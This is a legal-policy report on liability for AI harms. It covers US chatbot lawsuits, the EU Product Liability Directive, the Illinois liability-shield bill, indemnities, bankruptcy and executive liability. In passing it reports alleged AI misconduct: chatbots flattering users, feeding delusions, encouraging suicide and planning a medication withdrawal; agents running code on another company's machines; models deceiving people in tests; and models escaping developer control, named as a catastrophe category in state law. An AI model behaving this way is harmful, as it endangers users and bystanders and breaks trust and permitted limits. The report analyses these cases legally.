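OpenAI's argument is strong if ChatGPT only gave the gunman facts he could have found elsewhere. It would be weaker if the company had noticed signs of violence and done nothing, which is what British Columbia alleges in its own case over a school shooting.

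### Is the chatbot a defective product?

OpenAI also argues in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, and in its California filings it calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the judges agree, the product liability claims will fail, though plaintiffs could still try to prove ordinary negligence.

The plaintiffs' main complaint about the design is that ChatGPT is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. That may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who is suicidal or delusional. Focusing on design also helps the plaintiffs avoid defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment, as it has in the social media litigation. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on June 9, 2026 the judge upheld the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*,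 the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content it carried. Meta expects to win on appeal.

With a chatbot, it is harder to separate design from content. Instagram's users write the posts and Meta designs the app around them, but OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers. Section 230 is a poor defence because no other user wrote the harmful words, and according to the National Law Review, it is highly unlikely to succeed. The free-speech defence may be stronger, because a sycophantic chatbot does its damage through what it says, and a court that required it to flatter less would be changing its words. Character.AI's lawyers argued along these lines that Garcia's demands would violate users' right to receive speech. Her claim about age checks was easier to make, because a company can add an age check without changing the chatbot's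 answers.

### Proving carelessness from outside the company

A plaintiff in federal court must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible before they can demand the company's internal documents through discovery. Those documents may contain the best evidence of carelessness, such as test results and emails about a release. The victim's family often has the conversations with the model, but these show only what the model did, and the family may need an expert to explain what the developer should have done differently.

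Ramakrishnan expects independent experts to be hard to find. Many of those who test frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also need the developers' permission to study the models. Academic researchers have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry too. Ramakrishnan thinks someone with a strong case would probably find the evidence in the end, but that the cost of finding it lowers the settlement they can expect and may stop them suing.

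His remedy is the malfunction rule, under which a clear malfunction is enough to get a case to a jury. Normally, a judge ends a negligence case if the plaintiff has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Under this rule, the jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, but would not have to. The family would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the harm. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

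The idea comes from an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which covers accidents that seldom happen unless somebody has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that malfunction. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or deliberate tort if a human did it, or as conduct that breaks a clear safety expectation of the user or third parties. Courts could also combine the two definitions. Either definition would cover a chatbot that tells a plainly psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him.

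One weakness is that even a careful developer's model will sometimes malfunction if enough people use it. Suppose a careful developer's model does something this bad once in every 100 million conversations, and a careless developer's does so ten times as often. If both kinds of developer have the same total number of conversations, careless ones will cause ten of every eleven such incidents. Letting a jury infer carelessness from those odds is reasonable. But a careful developer whose model has a billion conversations a month will still cause ten incidents a month, and each could lead to a lawsuit. That is a reason to prefer the milder version of the rule, at least until judges know how often models malfunction.

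The rule would also do little to help the Florida State victims if ChatGPT only answered factual questions, because neither definition clearly covers a model that gives ordinary information to someone with a hidden plan.

### Whose act caused the harm?

Even if plaintiffs prove a defect, the developer can blame the user. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, which they tend to treat as that person's own choice. OpenAI's reply to the Raines relies partly on this reasoning. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the chatbot. It points out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and claims that he told ChatGPT he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and that people close to him had ignored his cries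 for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The full chat logs, which might show who is right, are under seal.

Four of the eight cases in the coordination request make a different argument, that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. A court can treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself. ChatGPT may have encouraged someone, but because the law requires a deliberate act, the plaintiffs would have to connect that encouragement to a human intention at OpenAI or persuade the court that none is needed.

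The terms of service matter much less when the victim was a bystander. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because the mother's was already in state court. The judge refused on April 13, 2026 (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide were not necessarily the same question, but he did not decide either one.

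The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI cannot easily defend itself by calling her death deliberate self-harm, but it could still point to its terms, under which users should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

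Terms of service can also send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case without a jury and usually out of public view. How far this would block injury claims is unclear, and a bystander like Adams never agreed to arbitrate. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, but that case was about competition in cloud computing.

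### Harm that the law may not count

A plaintiff can prove everything else and still lose because the law does not compensate the kind of harm they suffered. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit alleging that the betting company DraftKings had designed its service to be addictive. The judge held that product liability in New York requires a physical injury.

Older tort rules could be a problem for users who survive a harmful relationship with a chatbot. The 13-year-old in the Gemini case, whom the complaint calls Emma, allegedly planned her suicide with the chatbot's help but never attempted it. Her claims include defective design, negligence and a claim under California's new law on companion chatbots, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. That law lets people sue over certain injuries even if older tort rules would give them nothing. Google says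 it directs people in crisis to real-world support.

Victims of harm done by AI agents may run into the same problem, though the victims' suits described so far are all about things a chatbot said. California's case over the Hugging Face breach concerns agents, but the state brought it rather than a victim. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that repeatedly breaks into a company's online database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. Under current tort law the company would probably have no claim. In 2003 California's highest court rejected Intel's suit against a former employee who had flooded its staff with unwanted emails, because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Hugging Face would be in a better position, since OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of its machines, but it would still have to show that this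 impaired them.

A 2025 California law bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. Ramakrishnan's case for a wider duty of care rests partly on a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which allowed a fraud victim to sue a bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to commit fraud. Frontier developers have seen their models deceive people in tests, so it would be hard for them to claim they had no warning. A bank chooses and supervises its employees, but a developer also shapes how its model behaves, which arguably gives it more responsibility.

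### What a lawsuit can bring out

The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Several later plaintiffs make similar claims. The executor of Adams's estate also alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. No court has found any of these claims to be true. If the cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs can demand the emails and question the people involved under oath, and the evidence may support or undermine their claims about Altman.

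One objection to the malfunction rule is that families would have less reason to look for such evidence, since they could win without it. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but doubts that it would be large, because lawyers would still look. A jury is likely to award more if it learns that managers ignored warnings. He also thinks it unfair to make a grieving family spend more on its case so that the public can learn more about OpenAI.

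A settlement can stop this process early, as when Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and avoided a public trial on what Google's employees had known. Garcia had already drawn attention to part of the record by testifying to the Senate in September 2025. The exhibits to Garcia (2025) included the company's motion to dismiss.

The companies changed their products before any court ordered them to. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls and, according to Thubron, stopped ChatGPT discussing suicide with minors, although a month later it relaxed some other restrictions on conversations about mental health. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, because legislators and the press were also putting pressure on the companies.

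Payouts for harm caused by AI may come later. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over social media's harm to young people, as reported in Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states' power to sue helped make this settlement possible, and Florida and California have already sued OpenAI.

### Europe's easier path

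European Union legislation has settled several questions that American judges are still arguing about. The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone in Emma's position might have a claim without a physical injury.

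Under the directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can also ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The company can ask for protection of its trade secrets, but *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) notes that a court can do this by restricting who sees the documents. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

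If a company refuses to disclose the evidence, its product is presumed defective unless the company proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists this as one of three grounds for presuming a defect. The second is that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The third is that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, which is close to the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule. If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

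Some American claims might have failed even under these rules. Suicide cases would still raise questions about causation, and OpenAI could dispute whether Adam Raine's use was reasonably foreseeable. The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Developers may therefore argue that a chatbot's harmful answer was information rather than a software defect, much as Character.AI did in Florida.

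Only individuals can claim under the directive, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) lists other limits. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business, though a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable. Claimants have three years from when they learn of the harm, and normally no more than ten years from when the product went on sale. The directive also does not cover money a customer loses because an AI sales agent tricked them.

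The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 directive, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a substantial modification or update after that date may bring it under the new rules. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial for chatbots that change every few weeks.

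Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by the same date. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten others had published drafts. On December 4 Ireland still had no published draft, though its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until a country adopts the directive, people there generally cannot use it to sue a private company. Britain is further behind. In October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, and it will not report until late 2027.

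In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to cover cases that product liability leaves out. It would have made carelessness easier to prove by giving people access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume a causal link. The Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a wider retreat from regulation that followed a similar one in the US (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law.

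## Can a company or its leaders avoid paying?

Someone with a good case against an AI developer may still collect very little. A legislature can take away the right to sue, a contract can shift the cost to a customer, and a bankrupt company may have almost nothing left to pay. The executives who made the decisions seldom pay anything themselves.

### A shield for the worst harms

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model caused or helped to cause the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something,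 without meaningful human intervention, that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would get no protection. Press reports described the other conditions differently. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026), Munis described them as a public safety plan with nothing to enforce it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, also listed a transparency report. Both left out the requirement that the developer follow its plan before releasing the model. As worded, however, the bill did not require the developer to keep following the plan after release, when the public would be using the model.

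A developer needed neither document if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar plan could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from what it published, and no outsider had to check whether the plan was any good.

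Under that threshold, if a rogue agent had killed 99 people, their families could have sued for ordinary negligence, but one more death would have required all the families to prove recklessness. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm also changes the rule at 100 deaths, but in the opposite direction, making the developer pay even if it was careful.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would have most protected leaders who sincerely thought the risk was tiny. If victims could prove recklessness in one case in ten, the $1 million safeguard that prevents $2.5 million of expected harm would save a company only $250,000, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", and Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible".

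### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

OpenAI sent Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team to testify for the bill. She argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for state laws that prepare the way for federal ones. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for any they caused recklessly or deliberately.

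In May OpenAI changed its position, or at least its explanation. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability provision, had never commented on it, and had backed the bill for its contribution to a wider approach to safety. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require anyone to publish a safety plan. Publishing one was only a way to earn protection from liability, so without that protection there was almost nothing left in the bill to support.

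Cunningham had already said that the final version was highly unlikely to contain "sweeping liability relief", according to PPC Land. The bill never reached a final version. The Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Anthropic supported a rival bill, Senate Bill 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced a day before Cunningham's, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Munis reported that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The House bill with the same title and summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, does not create that liability. It requires chatbot companies to plan for those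 harms and report any deaths and injuries. The attorney general could fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation and a chatbot provider up to $50,000, but families would get no new right to sue. The bill's toughest rule was a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Miller traces back to SB 3261, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (Schweikert, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Before it passed, the bill lost the rules on children and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The final law mostly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

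The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent to the House, gives victims no right to sue over a violation but preserves whatever rights they already have. A family in Illinois can therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and its lawyers will be able to compare what the company did with what it promised publicly. Most of the Act's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $3 million fine is too small to matter much to them.

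### When a shield is a fair trade

Some liability shields have worked reasonably well. The US vaccine law of 1986 kept manufacturers in the market and paid injured people from a fund. American makers of high-risk medical devices are also protected from many state lawsuits, but only after the Food and Drug Administration has approved the device. The Supreme Court confirmed this protection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), noting that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. If experts have examined a product that closely, a jury's review may add little and could keep a useful product off the market.

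Nuclear plant operators have limited liability, but in return they insure each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, their insurance pools paid about $71 million, according to PPC Land. The Illinois bill would have given victims neither an agency's approval to rely on nor a fund to claim from. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance instead, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

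Supporters of a shield can argue that it gets companies to publish safety plans without resistance, and that one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. The first argument looks weak now that Illinois has obtained both safety plans and audits without giving companies anything in return. The second supports a single standard of care, which need not be lenient. Ketan Ramakrishnan's point that developers collect only part of the benefit of their models is a better argument. But he uses it to argue for negligence liability over strict liability, and the Illinois bill would have removed negligence liability as well.

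### The waiver that Bessent refused

In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent made a confused version of the same argument in Washington. He told a House committee that the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", FedScoop reported. He argued that nothing would do more for safety than making developers answer for their own systems. A week later, on CNBC, he described the companies as warning that they might destroy the world and then asking for a liability shield. He added that they "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle.

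Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Anyone who loses money because competitors agreed to limit what they sell can sue for three times the loss. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release models more slowly, a customer might argue that they had conspired to restrict supply. A waiver would block that lawsuit, but not one by Adam Raine's parents or Hugging Face.

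The two kinds of waiver are easy to confuse because lawyers also talk about "antitrust liability". In October, Koenig (2026) used that phrase in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* for the broad exemption AI companies were seeking from Congress and regulators. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to put such an exemption into the annual defence bill.

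The companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one merely to discuss safety with rivals. Several experts agreed, pointing to an earlier government statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. That reasoning covers talking about safety, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would be riskier. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because together they could keep competitors out.

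An antitrust waiver could still affect injury lawsuits indirectly. If the leading developers used it to write a common safety standard, each could cite that standard in court as industry custom, and so as proof of reasonable care, even if the standard was weak.

Federal preemption could also weaken lawsuits without explicitly shielding companies from liability. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on disclosure of risks, audits and incident reports. That would not obviously have affected negligence claims, but it would have reduced the evidence available to people who bring them. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that lets stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*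 (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

### Sending the bill to the customer

A company can also try to limit its liability by contract. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability to a user at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was more. Business customers had to indemnify (reimburse) OpenAI if an outsider sued over their use of its service.

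A contractual cap on liability protects a company less than it appears to when someone has died or been injured. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for negligence, because people need hospitals and have no power to negotiate with them. California courts usually do enforce such forms when people join a gym or go skiing. A chatbot that helps with homework is probably closer to the gym, while one that gives medical advice looks more like the hospital. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive does not let a company contract out of its liability to an injured person.

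An indemnity leaves the victim's rights intact but changes who ultimately pays. Suppose a small company with $2 million in assets builds an appointment service for clinics on a developer's model, and the model's mistake costs a patient $1 million. If the patient sues the developer and wins, the developer can recover the $1 million under the indemnity from the small company, which had no way of inspecting or retraining the model. The developer then loses most of its incentive to fix the model. If the mistake costs patients $50 million, the developer can recover at most $2 million and bears the rest. So indemnities protect developers best against frequent, modest harms.

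Sometimes the customer should pay. If a business puts a general chatbot on a suicide hotline against the developer's advice, that business could most easily have prevented the harm. But a standard contract makes every business customer responsible, regardless of who made the mistake. Small customers usually have to accept these terms, while large ones can negotiate better ones.

### Character.AI runs out of money

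Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to people's claims when a smaller AI company fails. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million. The sale still needed court approval.

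When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, lawsuits against it automatically stop. People with injury claims must then submit them to the bankruptcy court, as must landlords, suppliers and everyone else the company owes. Lenders with a claim on particular assets come first, and the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, are also paid before ordinary creditors, a group that generally includes injured people. If Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, any family that had settled with it but not yet received its money would be in the same position.

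Suppose twenty families each had a valid claim for $10 million, and the whole $32 million were available to pay them. Each would receive $1.6 million, or 16% of its claim. In practice the families would probably get less, because other creditors would take a share.

The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets normally takes them free of the old debts, so the chatbots can keep running while the claims stay behind with an empty company. Courts set some limits. When General Motors sold its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy, it did not tell owners of certain cars about an ignition switch defect that it knew or should have known about. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the sale could not cancel those owners' claims, because they had no chance to object. People the chatbots hurt after the sale can also sue the new owner for its own conduct.

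Families may still be able to recover from a richer defendant, because a bankruptcy filing does not usually stop lawsuits against other defendants. So it mattered that the judge in Megan Garcia's case let the claims against Google go ahead. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal that the Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. Part of the money bought out Character.AI's investors. The deal may have had nothing to do with lawsuits, but afterwards anyone who might sue Character.AI stood to recover much less from it.

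Creditors can ask a court to reverse payments a company made while insolvent if it got too little in return. This usually covers payments up to about four years old. To challenge the 2024 deal this way, they would have to show that Character.AI was insolvent at the time, which would be difficult if the deal had just brought in a large amount of cash.

### The lesson of Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, went through the same process on a far larger scale. In the decade or so before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, its owners, the Sackler family, took out about $11 billion, roughly three-quarters of the company's assets. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy themselves. They offered to pay several billion dollars into Purdue's bankruptcy if the court would cancel all claims against them, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal. Individual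 victims would have received between $3,500 and $48,000 before legal fees.

The Supreme Court rejected the arrangement by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), ruling that a bankruptcy court cannot cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. The Sacklers then offered more. Under the plan a judge approved in November 2025, they will pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, and people who refuse to release them can still sue. Victims waited longer for their money after the first deal collapsed, but they were not left with nothing, the outcome the dissenting justices had warned was possible.

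Under the ruling, an AI company's founders and investors cannot use its bankruptcy to end claims against themselves unless the claimants agree. But a claimant still needs a valid claim against the founder or investor, and usually has none against a shareholder who did nothing except own shares.

Financially healthy companies find it harder to avoid paying through bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson moved the claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. Courts rejected three such attempts between 2023 and 2025, the first because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Google or Microsoft would probably have the same difficulty unless the harm was large enough to threaten the parent company.

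### Why executives seldom pay

Limited liability means that a company's shareholders, including founders who own shares, can lose what they invested but not their personal assets. It doesn't cover what they do personally. An executive who commits or directs a tort can be liable alongside the company, which is why the Raines and the state of Florida sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. The difficulty is proving what the executive did. The Raines have a claim against Altman if they can show that he personally cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, but they may not have one if a committee did it.

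Even an executive who loses a lawsuit may not pay personally. Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company reimburse its officers for judgments and legal costs if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, but it usually excludes claims for bodily injury. In a death case, the executive therefore relies mostly on reimbursement from the company, which may be unable to pay if it becomes insolvent.

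Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. This duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 Delaware case, *Caremark*. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, for example that the directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or set one up and knowingly ignored it. For years almost every such claim failed. Then in 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no procedure for discussing food safety. A similar claim against Boeing's board over its 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

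Boeing's insurers paid that settlement, and the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The families of the dead got nothing from it. Outside directors rarely pay personally. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets.

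Another gap in the oversight duty is that Delaware courts apply it mainly to breaking the law. In a 2009 case, they refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because directors are expected to take business risks. As long as no law forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model, directors can describe the release as a business risk. State safety laws may narrow the gap a little, since a board that knowingly ignored the audits or incident reports required in Illinois would be ignoring a legal duty.

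### Making leaders answer in person

Ramakrishnan proposes personal liability for officers who fail to hire independent checkers. A court could tell fairly easily whether an officer had hired one, without understanding the model. Personal liability would also partly address the judgment-proof problem. An officer spends the company's money on safety but would pay a personal judgment with their own, so even a liability of a few million dollars might change the officer's decision at a company that could never pay for a catastrophe.

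Personal liability could also make officers too cautious. An officer who risks personal ruin but gets only a small share of the profits might refuse releases that most people would want. Limiting the liability to a failure to hire checkers reduces this danger, because a nervous officer can hire them, but it also tempts officers to hire friendly ones. The proposal would achieve little if the company could reimburse the officer, so any such law would need to forbid that.

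Some historical evidence suggests that bankers are more careful when their own property is at stake. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. State laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in new marriages. A banker who married after the change therefore had less to lose if his bank failed than one who married before it. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, were more likely to keep bad loans alive, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

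This is better evidence than most because the date of a banker's wedding has little to do with how reckless the banker is. But the main risk it measures is losing money when a bank fails, which a banker could foresee. An AI founder worth billions of dollars also might not be deterred by a liability that would have ruined a banker in 1873.

Britain has a modern version for finance. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine the manager, provided they prove the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This removes the defence that a committee made the decision, which is the weakness of the American cases. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

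The best-known fines have been small. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, is a closer parallel to AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready. TSB had to pay £48.65 million. Abarca's failure was much like the one Ramakrishnan has in mind, since he relied on assurances without checking them properly.

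Researchers cannot easily tell whether the British rules make banks safer, because the rules took effect at the same time as tougher ones on capital and bonuses. When the Bank of England's regulator reviewed the British rules in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed reported better behaviour, but firms have a reason to say this to their regulator. The written statements may matter more than the fines, because a manager who knows they will be named as responsible for a failure has a reason to ask questions beforehand.

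American law goes further in one field, food safety. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, a father and son, to three months in prison on the same principle after their eggs gave thousands of people salmonella. The doctrine depends on a statute that makes selling contaminated food a crime whatever the seller intended, and no similar statute applies to releasing an unsafe AI model.

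### Bills that would make companies pay more

Some legislators want to widen liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Judges in the chatbot cases have disagreed on whether they are. Under the bill, injured people and the federal and state attorneys general could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design or a missing warning. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

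The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a similar bill, would make a business that uses an AI system liable as if it were the developer if the business substantially changed the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and the misuse caused the harm. This divides liability more sensibly than a standard indemnity, because the customer pays for harm caused by its own decisions and the developer pays for harm caused by the model.

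Senate negotiators have been working on a broader federal law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Victims would gain if they could sue for a breach of the new duty themselves. If only the government could enforce the duty, and courts counted state negligence claims among the laws the bill overrode, the bill would instead help companies avoid paying victims.

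Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the present Congress, and Durbin is retiring. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Liability may be one of the easier subjects to agree on, since Hawley has already backed a bill and Bessent has told Congress that holding developers responsible is the best safeguard.

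## What must developers disclose, and does it change what they do?

Congress is still arguing about who should pay for harm from AI, but three states have already passed laws that mostly require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The hope is that companies will behave better if others can see what they are doing.

### How publishing something could make a company safer

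Suppose a developer publishes a promise to monitor every test of its models' hacking skills. If it skips the monitoring and an agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can use the promise against it in a negligence case. If it reports the break-in quickly, the government can tell other hospitals to fix the same flaw. Customers may move to a competitor and investors may sell their shares. A company that expects to be sued or to lose customers or investors has a reason to do the monitoring.

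Lawyers and officials can act on a developer's report or warning only if they read it. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compared disclosure laws in many fields and concluded that they work best when people get the information as they are making a decision, and when companies notice that those decisions have changed. A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door reaches diners as they choose where to eat, but few people read a safety framework before they open a chatbot.

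### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if one could. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide what to promise.

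When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

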